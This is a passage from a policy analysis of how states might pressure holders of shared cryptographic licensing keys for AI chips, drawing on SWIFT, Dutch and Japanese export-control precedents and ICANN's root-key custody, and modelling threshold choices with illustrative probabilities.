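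Japan and the Netherlands also shared much of the American concern about China's military, so their agreement is weak evidence of how an ally that rejects Washington's aim would respond. Their common refusal to ban repairs may also have protected them, because to punish both, the United States would have had to confront the two allies whose cooperation its equipment controls most needed.

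## Whether the same pressure would work on a chip key holder

No state has ever held a share in a chip licensing key, so the comparison with SWIFT, ASML and Tokyo Electron needs a hypothetical holder. Suppose a mid-sized ally of the United States holds one of five shares, and any three holders together can license a chip for a month. The ally keeps its share in a government building in its capital, inside a secure module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the share. The ally hosts American troops, exports heavily to the United States and buys nearly all its AI chips from American companies.

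The table applies the six questions about chokepoint holders to the three companies and this ally. The question about losses has two rows, one for complying and one for refusing.

| | SWIFT in 2018 | ASML | Tokyo Electron | The imagined ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American legal reach | Could penalise its directors' banks | Covers its American parts | Covers machines containing chips made with American technology | None over the key share, but some over its chips and suppliers |
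| Main loss from complying | European penalties | Chinese sales | Chinese sales, and minerals for other Japanese firms | Control over its own chips |
| Main loss from refusing | Access to dollars | American parts | Freedom to export | New chips, trade, military protection |
| Home government's view | Opposed the American aim | Largely shared it | Largely shared it | The holder is the government |
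| Can Washington see compliance? | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Usually at once |
| Substitutes | No comparable network | None for its best machines | Some rival toolmakers | Other holders can sign, but few other firms sell comparable chips |
| Who could retaliate | The EU, which was divided | The EU against Washington, China against the Dutch | China against Japan | The ally itself, by refusing signatures Washington wants |

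No American agency has authority over a foreign government's signing device, so Washington would have to threaten something else that the ally needed.

### Dependence and visible signatures

The ally's position would be closest to Japan's. It would rely on the United States for protection and trade, and also for the chips themselves.

Few countries have much AI computing of their own. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the sites where cloud companies rent out computing, and in nine of them those sites have no AI chips. A country with so few chips would quickly feel the loss of a shipment.

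Washington could also check compliance more easily than in the earlier cases. Seven years after the Dutch first kept ASML's best machines out of China, American officials still suspected that one had got in. If each key holder signs licences separately, anyone with a copy of a licence can verify the ally's signature in well under a second. If the holders use fragments of one key, the finished signature doesn't show who took part, but the holders normally exchange messages to produce it, so an American holder in the same signing round would know whether the ally had taken part.

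A threat is more effective when compliance is easy to check, because the coercer is less likely to miss a refusal or punish an ally that has complied. Checking that an ally is withholding its signature is harder, since the ally could secretly join two other holders in signing a licence. But the chips would then keep running, and the coercer would have a strong reason to look for them.

### Chip supply as leverage

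In November 2026 the United States showed how it could use chip supplies to influence other governments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November, requires an American licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. The rule lets the commerce secretary add other countries, and it exempts companies headquartered in the United States if certain reports are filed.

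The exemption reduces what the United States would lose from a cut-off. Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian one are both building data centres in Johor. If Washington stops approving licences, the Malaysian company gets no chips, but the American one can keep building, so Nvidia loses only one of its two customers.

The rule also ties supply to how governments behave. Officials reviewing a licence application will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The Bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls. The Commerce Department could tighten chip licensing quickly because, according to a Reuters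 report in The Standard, American law lets it block exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress.

The rule can also cover chips that have already left the United States. It applies to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A foreign data centre that starts serving such customers after installing its chips needs American permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the de minimis rule provides no exemption, however small the share of American content.

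Within days, Malaysia promised to cooperate. "We will comply," its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told an interviewer on 25 November, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the trade ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements. Malaysia is also preparing a law that would make data centres declare their chips. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said it would cover only processors subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

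It is hard to tell how much of this Washington forced. Malaysia had tightened its own rules on American AI chips in July, four months earlier, and Johari announced the disclosure law a few days before the American rule appeared. The threatened loss was also modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that a six-month disruption to data centres, with a quarter of construction postponed, would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Malaysia may have agreed quickly only because it had little to lose by complying.

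Malaysia, like the Netherlands and Japan, was asked only to keep chips from a third party. But the rule lets officials judge each application by American foreign policy interests, a test broad enough that they could hold up an ally's chips until the ally signed a licence.

A key share would not protect the ally if the United States barred American companies from shipping it chips. The ally's existing chips would keep running as long as any three holders signed, but its key share would not help it get new ones. If its chips last five years and it normally replaces a fifth of them each year, it would lose two-fifths of its working chips in a two-year stoppage.

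### Pressure on the people who sign

Someone has to operate the secure module, and the coercer could threaten that person instead of the state. American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, show what this might involve. The United States is not a member of the court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people who helped the court investigate Americans or citizens of allies such as Israel. The first target was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who is British. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors, including citizens of France, Canada and Slovenia.

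The sanctions freeze any property these officials have in the United States and forbid American companies from providing them services. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. He had also lost access to his bank accounts in Britain.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed part of this, saying that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. Khan evidently lost his account while the court kept its own, but it is unclear whether Microsoft switched his off or the court removed him so that its other users wouldn't risk losing American software.

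Slovenia called on the EU to use its Blocking Statute against the sanctions, but the EU had not done so by the end of 2025. By then the court had still not withdrawn the warrant for Netanyahu, and it had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

Judges may be unusually hard to intimidate, since giving in would discredit their court. A technician who looks after a signing device has less reason to accept losing credit cards and foreign travel. But the ally's ministers would decide whether to sign, and they could replace a frightened technician.

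The United States has also sanctioned serving ministers of an ally. In August 2018 it targeted Turkey's justice and interior ministers over the detention of an American pastor, Andrew Brunson. A Turkish court released him in October, and the United States lifted the sanctions three weeks later. It had also raised tariffs on Turkish steel and aluminium while Turkey's currency was falling sharply, so the sanctions were probably only part of the reason for his release.

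### Why a government could hold out longer than a firm

The ally's ministers, unlike SWIFT's directors or ASML's managers, have no American customers to lose, and they answer to voters who may object to a foreign government deciding what their country signs. They also have more reason than company directors to worry about setting a precedent.

The Netherlands and Japan both refused for years to ban repairs of chipmaking machines in China, although they depended on the United States in many of the same ways as an allied key holder would. Foreign objections may also have helped end the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule to license chip exports worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American partners. But that administration had little attachment to its predecessor's rule, so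 the protests may not have been decisive.

The ally could also retaliate within the licensing scheme by refusing to sign licences for American data centres, if those needed them too. Aarne and Petrie think states lagging in AI could use the power to disable others' chips as a bargaining tool to make the leaders slow down or share technology, without often disabling any. Under a three-of-five rule, one refusal would not stop any American chips, but other holders that resented American pressure could also refuse.

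Threatening a key holder could also put off countries that had not yet bought the chips. If they saw the United States punish a key holder over one signature, they might conclude that sharing the key offered no real protection, and decide against licensed chips. This gives the United States a reason to hold back while the scheme is new, but that reason would weaken once most countries depended on the chips.

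### A demand to sign

The United States wanted SWIFT, the Netherlands and Japan to stop serving certain customers. Telling an ally that held a key to withhold licences from a Chinese-owned data centre would closely resemble those demands. The United States might instead tell the ally to sign a licence or a rule change that the ally opposed. The nearest precedent for that in the three cases is the Treasury's demand for SWIFT's records after 2001, but SWIFT was under a legal order, which a foreign government would not be.

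In 2019 the Dutch government stopped the sale of an ASML machine by letting a licence expire, without formally refusing anything. An ally that holds a key could comply just as quietly with a demand to withhold its signature. If the demand were to sign, however, the ally could resist by doing nothing and blame a technical fault or a slow cabinet.

An ally loses almost no revenue by signing a licence. Dutch and Japanese ministers heard from toolmakers that would lose sales in China, but no company loses a sale when an official approves a licence. The ally may lose some control over its own chips, and how much depends on what it signs.

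Suppose Washington threatens to cost the ally $1 billion in trade. The ally sees a 50% chance of punishment if it refuses and a 10% chance even if it signs. According to the earlier inequality, it should accept any demand that costs it less than $400 million. A one-month licence for a foreign data centre it distrusts might bring embarrassment and added risk equivalent to a $10 million loss, so it should sign.

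A rule change that let Washington stop the ally's own chips would be a much bigger concession. If those chips are worth $3 billion to the ally and it sees a 20% chance that Washington will someday disable them, signing has an expected cost of $600 million, and the ally should refuse. But if Washington split the change into two steps that each cost $300 million, an ally that considered each step separately would accept both. Dutch export controls also grew in stages, although new evidence about Chinese chipmaking may have justified some of the additions.

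The ally might not immediately see how a rule change would harm it. Petrie and colleagues would let the holders shorten or lengthen the interval at which chips must receive new firmware. Shortening it from three months to two weeks might look like an ordinary security measure, but in a later dispute the ally would have about a sixth of the time to negotiate before its chips stopped. Aarne and Petrie give a more obvious example, in which a controlling share of the voters approves a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one state.

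The precedents make it likely that an ally under pressure would withhold licences from a third party, especially if it shared Washington's concern. It would probably also sign an occasional licence it disliked, because doing so would do it little harm and would be easy to keep quiet. The precedents are much weaker evidence on whether it would sign away control of its own chips, but it would have more to lose, which suggests it would resist harder if it understood what it was signing.

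### China as the coercing power

China could put pressure on the same ally. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in cars, wind turbines and weapons. This gives China leverage even over a country with no chip industry, because carmakers would press their government to give way, as Toyota's warning to Japan's government in 2024 suggests.

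In October 2025 China went further and adopted a rule much like the American de minimis rule. Some foreign-made goods would have needed a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A $50 million machine could have been covered if it contained $50,000 worth of them. That November, China suspended the rule for a year as part of its deal with Washington.

China might want the ally to sign licences for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, or to withhold them from a data centre serving Taiwan's armed forces. China could not threaten to withdraw military protection, and the ally could reduce its dependence on Chinese magnets by stockpiling them or buying them elsewhere. But new mines and refineries take years to build, while a car factory can run short of magnets within weeks.

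The ally could also face opposing demands from the United States and China. China's foreign ministry called the American chip rule of November 2026 economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. The ministry was responding to Washington, but a government that helps enforce the rule has to consider that China might punish it too.

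Chinese threats give allies more to lose by obeying Washington, and they probably helped Japan refuse a repair ban. But they would not make a key holder independent. An ally that expected punishment whether it signed or refused might delay, and without its signature the chips would stop, which would help whichever power wanted that.

### Going around the key holders

Washington might not need the ally's signature. If American law covers the chip's designer, its firmware-signing key or the factory that makes it, Washington could try to change which signatures the chip requires instead of persuading the key holders. New firmware might remove the holders' power over chips already in use, and new chips might leave the factory without the shared key.

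The American government might not be able to compel a company to do this. In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The phone would accept the software only with Apple's signature. Apple contested the order, and the Justice Department dropped the case in March after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court decided the question. A chipmaker might be easier to press, because it needs the Commerce Department's permission for many of its exports. In November 2026 Nvidia agreed to require chip tracking at some foreign cloud companies, while Congress was still debating whether to make tracking compulsory.

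Control over chip production is more widely spread. Aarne and Petrie note that no single country has the complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. A state able to make its own chips could leave the scheme by producing some without the licensing mechanism, but Aarne and Petrie expect this would happen gradually enough for others to react. The ally would have little say in production unless it supplied something essential, as the Netherlands does. American export rules also apply to foreign chip factories that use American equipment.

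A state that could bypass the rules on its own chips would have even more power if the others still needed its signature. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a state could refuse to sign updates for everyone else, shutting down their chips while its own kept running. Under a three-of-five rule, two other holders would also have to refuse, unless the state also controlled the firmware.

Petrie and colleagues would make the design public and let every party monitor the supply chain. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. If someone had secretly altered 1,000 devices, inspectors who tested one in every 1,000 finished devices would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of the altered ones. This would help against hidden tampering, but not against new firmware that a government openly ordered a company to release.

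Aarne and Petrie also describe a design with two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, in which the chip locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could approve a forbidden use alone, but either could still stop the chip, so the design would not protect the ally from being cut off.

An ally offered a key share should find out who can change the chip's firmware before deciding how well to guard that share. If one American company can replace the list of accepted keys by itself, Washington doesn't need the ally's cooperation, only the company's.

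## How many key holders a dominant power would have to win over

Under a three-of-five rule, no single ally can license a chip or block a licence alone. A dominant power therefore has to win over several key holders. The number depends on the threshold and on whether the power wants a licence signed or withheld.

### The two counts

Suppose *n* states, including the dominant power, hold one share each, and *t* of them must sign. Suppose also that every other state, left alone, would do the opposite of what the dominant power wants.

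To force approval, the dominant power has to win over *t* − 1 other holders, because its own signature is one of the *t* required.

To block a licence that needs *t* of *n* signatures, a dominant power that holds one key must leave at most *t* − 1 holders willing to sign. Withholding its own signature leaves *n* − 1 willing holders, so it must win over (*n* − 1) − (*t* − 1) = *n* − *t* of them.

With five holders, the counts are:

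| Signatures needed | Others to win over to force approval | Others to win over to force refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 |

The two counts always add up to *n* − 1, which is four here, so each time the threshold rises by one, the dominant power must win over one more holder to force approval and one fewer to force refusal. It can license any chip alone if one signature is enough, and block any chip alone if all five holders must sign. If three of five must sign, it has to win over two other holders to force either outcome.

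Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), an early paper on threshold schemes, recommends this middle setting for keeping a key safe. When *n* = 2*t* − 1, as in three of five, the owner can lose *t* − 1 pieces and still recover the key, while a thief with *t* − 1 pieces cannot. When states hold the pieces, a lost piece is like a state that withholds its signature, and a stolen piece is like a state that signs on another's orders. A three-of-five scheme tolerates two of either, but the dominant power's own share already counts as one of the two.

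The dominant power has fewer holders to win over if some already agree with it. A holder that doesn't answer has in effect refused. When all five holders can respond, a three-of-five rule makes approval and refusal equally hard to force. But if one holder's signing device is broken, the dominant power still needs two others to force approval and only one to force refusal.

A power that holds no share has to win over one more holder than a power that holds one, whether it wants to force a licence through or block it. If China held none of the five shares, it would have to win over three states in either case.

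The shares also need not be equal, and Aarne and Petrie consider a voting system in which some states have more votes than others. If the dominant power had two of five votes, three other states had one each, and the threshold were three, it could pass or block a rule by winning over one other state. Aarne and Petrie say a state can block a rule alone with *n* − *k* votes, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the threshold, but it needs one more than that. With five votes and a threshold of three, a state with two votes cannot block a rule alone, because the other three votes are enough to pass it.

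### An illustration with probabilities

A dominant power's chance of success depends on both these counts and how readily each holder yields. Nobody has measured the latter for chip keys, so the probabilities here are invented. Suppose each of the four other holders has a 0.2 chance of yielding, independently of the others.

The chance that none of the four yields is 0.8^4 = 0.4096, and the chance that exactly one yields is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8^3, also 0.4096. Under a three-of-five rule, the dominant power needs at least two to yield, whether it wants approval or refusal. The chance of that is 1 − 0.4096 − 0.4096, or about 0.18.

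If approval takes four of five keys, a dominant power that holds one key needs three of the other four holders to force approval. If each of them yields independently with probability 0.2, the chance that at least three yield is 4 × 0.2^3 × 0.8 + 0.2^4, or about 0.03. The power needs only one other holder to force refusal, and the chance that at least one yields is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 0.59.

The next table gives the results for all four thresholds, and for holders that yield half the time.

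| Signatures needed | Approval forced, if each yields with chance 0.2 | Refusal forced, if each yields with chance 0.2 | Approval forced, if each yields with chance 0.5 | Refusal forced, if each yields with chance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Certain | 0.002 | Certain | 0.06 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.002 | Certain | 0.06 | Certain |

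Adding holders helps only if most of them are fairly firm. With nine holders and a threshold of five, the dominant power needs four of the other eight for either purpose. If each has a 0.2 chance of yielding, the dominant power's chance of success falls from 0.18 to 0.06. If each has a 0.5 chance, it falls only from 0.69 to 0.64.

How the weakness is spread also matters. Suppose one of the four other holders in the five-state scheme is very exposed to pressure and yields with a chance of 0.6, while the rest yield with chances of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The average is still 0.2. Under three of five, the dominant power's chance of winning over enough holders falls to 0.12, because it needs two and only the exposed one is likely to yield. Under four of five, its chance of forcing a refusal rises to 0.68, because it needs only one.

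### When one power presses all the holders

These calculations assume that each holder decides independently, which is doubtful when the same government is pressing all of them. The holders would probably buy their chips from the same American companies, and one change to American export rules could threaten them all. The rule of November 2026 imposed the same licence requirement on five countries at once. Holders would also watch each other, as the Dutch and Japanese governments did over export controls.

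Suppose Washington makes a serious threat in one dispute out of four. In that dispute, each holder has a 0.8 chance of yielding, and in the other three none yields. Over many disputes, each holder still yields a fifth of the time, but they now tend to yield together.

Under three of five, the chance of forcing either result rises from 0.18 to 0.24. Under four of five, the chance of forcing approval rises from 0.03 to 0.20, while the chance of forcing refusal falls from 0.59 to 0.25. A high threshold therefore gives much less protection against forced approval than the independent calculation suggests. These figures are averages, and a scheme can do much worse in the disputes that matter most. When Washington is serious, it can force the result under three of five 97% of the time.

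Engineers face a related problem. NIST, the American standards agency, describes threshold schemes as meeting their security goals even if an attacker compromises *f* of the *n* components. One attack may compromise more than *f* if all the components run the same faulty software, and engineers can reduce that risk by using different software in each. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued its first call for multi-party threshold schemes, to build a public body of reference material. Better cryptography will not solve the political version of the problem, because a holder's device still works as intended when its government signs under threat.

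Key holders can also resist together, as Britain, France, Italy and West Germany did over the gas pipeline in 1982. A shared interest like theirs would make forced approval and forced refusal less likely under any threshold that requires the dominant power to win over at least one holder.

### Any one signature or all of them

A scheme can use different thresholds for different decisions. Aarne and Petrie suggest nearly opposite ones for rule changes and operating licences.

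In the basic design, a rule change needs signatures from every state or group of states on a short list of approvers. If the dominant power is one of five approvers, it has to win over the other four to force through a rule they oppose. Under the suggested approach to licences, a signature from any one of a set of major states could be enough. A chip would then stop only if all of them refused, so with five such states, the dominant power would again have to win over the other four to shut anyone down.

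This combination makes it harder to force a bad rule than a refused licence. The bad rule is more damaging because it can take away the other holders' power to undo it, whereas a refused licence stops chips that people are using.

If every approver must sign a rule change, the dominant power can block a change that the other four want. Aarne and Petrie point out that the most risk-tolerant approver would then largely decide how much risk the system accepts, and that adding approvers would probably increase that risk further.

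If any one of the five states can license a chip alone, the others cannot restrain the dominant power's data centres, because the dominant power can license its own chips. Four states also cannot shut down a data centre that they believe is building weapons if the fifth keeps licensing its chips. The rule also makes theft and bribery easier, because a smuggler needs to corrupt only the weakest state. Shamir warned that keeping several copies of a key in different places increases the danger from break-ins, betrayal and mistakes, and letting each of five states license any chip creates much the same danger.

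Petrie and colleagues present the choice more neutrally. A licence could be valid with a signature from any one of a set of governments, or it could need signatures from all or most of them to make its use internationally accountable. Accepting any one signature protects a country from being cut off, while requiring all or most of them gives each government some control over what the others do with their chips. A small state that mainly fears losing its own computing should prefer the first rule, but a state that mainly fears its rivals' AI might accept the risk of being cut off under the second.

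Several earlier proposals lean towards requiring everyone's signature. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that would begin a workload only after all parties had signed it, and compares this to the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which several authorised people must open together. It calls the idea speculative and says it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would similarly distribute the power to begin a frontier training run, the large computation that produces a leading AI model.

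The nuclear comparison works best for training runs that have not started. A locked weapon is usually the safe outcome, and a developer whose training run never begins mainly loses time and money. Requiring every key holder to sign is much riskier for the licences that keep existing chips running, since a hospital or bank might depend on those chips. Under that rule, the dominant power could stop them without winning over anybody.

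Middle thresholds still offer little protection when there are few key holders. With three blocs and a threshold of two, the dominant bloc needs only one partner to secure either an approval or a refusal. Aarne and Petrie give a version of this example, in which two of three blocs threaten not to renew the current rules unless the third makes concessions.

### Which thresholds the past cases resemble

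The demands on SWIFT, the Netherlands and Japan were all for refusal, so only the counts for forced refusal apply to them.

SWIFT in 2018 resembles a scheme with one key holder. Banks had no comparable network to switch to, so the United States had to win over only SWIFT. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for chips, in which one central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, issues the licences. An outside power would need to win over only that authority to get a licence approved or refused. If a treaty body decided by vote, the outcome would depend on its voting rule.

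Any one member state could have blocked the EU's 2012 order for SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, because EU sanctions needed unanimous agreement. But that rule did not protect the banks in 2018, when the United States pressed SWIFT directly.

ASML was also a single holder, as the only maker of EUV machines. But a shipment needed both the company's cooperation and a Dutch export licence, so winning over either the company or the government was enough to block it, as it would be under a rule that every key holder must sign. The Dutch government stopped the 2019 sale, and ASML reportedly cancelled some later shipments that the government had licensed.

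The 2023 equipment controls come closest to a rule under which any one signature is enough. Dutch or Japanese companies could have developed substitutes for American tools, so keeping such tools from China required all three governments to restrict them. With *n* = 3 and *t* = 1, the United States had to win over *n* − *t* = 2 others, and it did. The any-one licence also relies on the difficulty of getting every state to refuse, so this case is a warning, although both allies largely shared the American aim.

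The cases also don't show how likely a key holder is to yield. The Netherlands and Japan both restricted sales and both declined to ban repairs, so the same government may yield to one demand and resist another. Their matching decisions are only weak evidence that allies' decisions are correlated, because two governments that tossed a coin over each demand would match on both a quarter of the time.

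A shared key would also limit the effect of one holder giving in. Iranian banks lost their connection when SWIFT gave in, but if one ally gave in under a three-of-five rule, three others could still sign. Washington would gain less by punishing that ally, but the ally might give in more readily, since it could tell its voters that the chips would keep running without its signature. If two allies reasoned this way and Washington also withheld its signature, the chips would stop.

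## Custody rules that make coercion harder

The threshold determines how many governments a dominant power has to win over. Other custody rules can make each government harder to win over, or limit the damage if it gives in. A designer would probably start with rules that the chips enforce, because a minister under pressure cannot waive them, and then add political safeguards.

### Who must sign a rule change

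In the basic flexHEG design that Aarne and Petrie propose, a rule change must be signed by every approver on a short list of major states or blocs. The factory puts the approvers' public keys into each chip during assembly. The Netherlands and Japan each tightened their export controls under American pressure, and each concession took effect when that country made it. If a rule change needs every approver's signature, one approver's concession has no effect until all the others have signed.

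Agreement among approvers is slow, which is a bigger problem if AI is developing quickly. States that are not approvers also have less reason to join, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one approver.

The main alternative is to require a supermajority of votes to pass a rule, such as four of five. No single state could then block a rule that the others thought urgent, but the others could also impose a rule on a state that opposed it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes, which would in effect make them approvers. They think states might accept being outvoted if they could not predict who would end up in the minority. An ally that buys nearly all its chips from American companies may be able to predict that it would be in the minority, so it should prefer to be an approver.

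### When the holders disagree

FlexHEG rules would expire every few months, or every month at first so that the holders could fix bugs quickly. If every approver must sign the next set of rules, any one of them can stop all the chips by refusing.

The holders could avoid this by letting a smaller group extend the current rules. If one signature were enough, nobody could force a new rule on the others by threatening a shutdown. But cheating would also be easy. If all five holders agreed on a stricter rule after discovering a new danger, one of them could secretly extend the old rule and keep using it in some of its own data centres.

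Aarne and Petrie offer three partial remedies. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes cheating harder but a shutdown easier. Chips could prove to outsiders which rules they are running, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Each approver could also keep its key in a device that numbers everything it signs. This would stop the approver from approving two conflicting versions, but engineers have yet to work out the details.

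The holders could instead accept the veto, so that AI development continued only while every major state consented. Aarne and Petrie think this might suit chips used for AI research better than chips that run finished systems. A veto would protect a small approver from having rules imposed on it, but the dominant power alone could stop research everywhere.

### A state that has escaped the rules

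A veto is most dangerous when held by a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. That state can refuse to sign an update that would block the workaround, or one that would free the other states to respond. Extending the current rules keeps the other states' chips running but leaves those states bound by restrictions their rival has escaped. Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility of this could make the agreement unacceptable to key states.

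A simple model in the same work shows why the veto matters. Give continued cooperation a value of 1, and give both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Let *V* be the value of winning an AI race, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is worth *V*(1 − *d*)*w* on average, so a state that cares only about these outcomes will keep to it when

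*V*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use *V* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1 as an example, so a state should cooperate if *w*, its chance of winning, is below about 0.74. If the others could quickly change the rules and the state had a 60% chance of winning, cheating would be worth 0.81, compared with 1 for cooperating, so it should cooperate. If its veto hindered the others and raised that chance to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08, and it should cheat.

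A designer could use the flexibility in *Technical Options* to require approval from four of five holders for security repairs and from all five for other changes. Somebody would still have to decide what counted as a repair, and four holders could disguise a hostile rule as a repair.

### Computing that nobody can switch off

When its rules expired, a chip could fall back on a permanent baseline instead of stopping. The baseline would allow any computation in a small cluster with limited connections to other chips. It could also allow work that an authority had already approved, such as running an AI model that had passed safety tests.

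A baseline built into the chip would reduce what an ally could lose by refusing a demand. In 2018 the United States said that Iran could still use SWIFT for humanitarian purposes, but that exception depended on American policy. If the exception were in the chip, an ally's hospitals could keep running an approved model while its ministers continued to refuse.

The same exception would protect a smuggler with a small cluster. Aarne and Petrie also expect that a baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions. They doubt that major states would accept being limited to it indefinitely, since that would keep them out of advanced AI research.

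Limits on future rules would protect key holders from concessions they might later make. Ideally, the chip would reject any rule that put a particular state at a disadvantage, but disadvantage is hard to define precisely enough for a chip to check. A ratchet, which allows rules only to become looser, is more practical. Key holders could create one by making updates voluntary, because chip owners would install only those that gave them more freedom.

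A ratchet would prevent gradual tightening like that which the Dutch government accepted for ASML's machines. It would also stop the key holders from adding a restriction if they discovered a new danger, and owners could leave security flaws unrepaired. Aarne and Petrie can imagine using a ratchet if the rules began very strict, perhaps after a serious accident, and relaxed as particular uses proved safe.

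### Where the keys are kept

People from many countries already help to guard a key that the internet uses. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into computers' numerical addresses. A security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures that let a computer detect a forged answer, and those signatures ultimately depend on one root key. ICANN, an American non-profit that coordinates domain names, manages the root key through its IANA service and usually holds a signing ceremony every three months.

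Each of the two key sites has seven volunteers, and three of them must take part to activate the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) excludes anyone affiliated with ICANN from serving as a volunteer. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists only one of the 14 under the United States, but both sites are in that country. The August 2026 ceremony took place in El Segundo, California (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026), and the November one in Culpeper, Virginia (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 63*, 2026).

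Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), each of these volunteers holds a key to a safe deposit box inside the site, not a piece of the root key. The box opens only with a second key, which a staff member holds. The credentials in the boxes activate a device that contains the whole root key. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a recovery key, but the encrypted backups it unlocks are in the same two American sites.

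The pandemic showed that staff could sign without the volunteers in the room. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) describes the sites as "expressly designed" to allow this in an emergency. In March 2020 Kim Davies, the head of IANA, told a mailing list that staff could obtain the volunteers' keys in advance or drill open their boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the system.

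The volunteers then transferred what they held to ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020), only seven people would be in the secure facility for the April ceremony, and the volunteers would take part remotely.

ICANN had good reasons for doing this and planned to stream the ceremony online. But if staff can use the key without the volunteers, a government that controls the building and can compel the staff probably could too. The volunteers make secret misuse much harder, but if a government seized the key openly, they might only be able to protest.

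ICANN also had a last resort in 2020, which was to ask network operators to stop checking the signatures, although it expected a high risk of widespread outages. Licensed chips might lack this fallback, because their owners could not turn off the licence check.

Each holder of a chip key would therefore need a working signing device in its own territory. Local custody would avoid the weakness that SWIFT created by keeping records in Virginia. But five sites are harder to guard than two, and a small state may be less able to keep out foreign spies. The state would also have to trust whoever made the device.

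### Approval by two domestic bodies

A key holder could divide its share between two institutions, such as the cabinet and a parliamentary committee, so that both had to approve a signature. Washington would then have to win over both to get one. An independent committee might have asked why the Dutch government let ASML's licence lapse in 2019 without a public decision.

Requiring two bodies to sign makes it easier for Washington to block a signature, because it needs to win over only one of them. A designer could require both bodies to approve a rule change but let either renew an ordinary licence.

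The second body also has to be independent. Aarne and Petrie mention dividing a state's votes among several representatives, but expect the state to make them vote together. A regulator whom the prime minister can dismiss would offer little protection. A parliamentary committee would be more independent, but slower and more likely to leak.

### Published requests and waiting periods

Holders could agree to publish every request to sign or withhold a signature, along with their answer. A government could then no longer present a refusal made under pressure as a mere delay. ICANN's 2022 exchange with Ukraine shows how a published request can work.

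On 28 February, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to sanction Russia by revoking its national internet domains, including .ru, arranging the cancellation of security certificates for websites using them, and shutting down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby (2022), refused on 2 March, describing ICANN as an independent technical organisation. ICANN published both letters on its website.

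Marby replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority". Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* suggests that the request arguably misunderstood ICANN's powers, so the refusal was partly a statement of what ICANN could not do. Ukraine also had few ways to punish ICANN. SWIFT also refused political requests in 2014, but gave in when the United States threatened sanctions in 2018. ICANN's refusal is therefore good evidence that a narrow mandate makes requests easier to refuse, but weak evidence that an organisation could withstand a serious threat.

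Publication has drawbacks for the holder too. It could invite the kind of retaliation that the Netherlands and Japan probably hoped to avoid by keeping their 2023 understanding with Washington secret. A published answer also lets the coercer check whether the holder complied. And officials can still make the threat privately.

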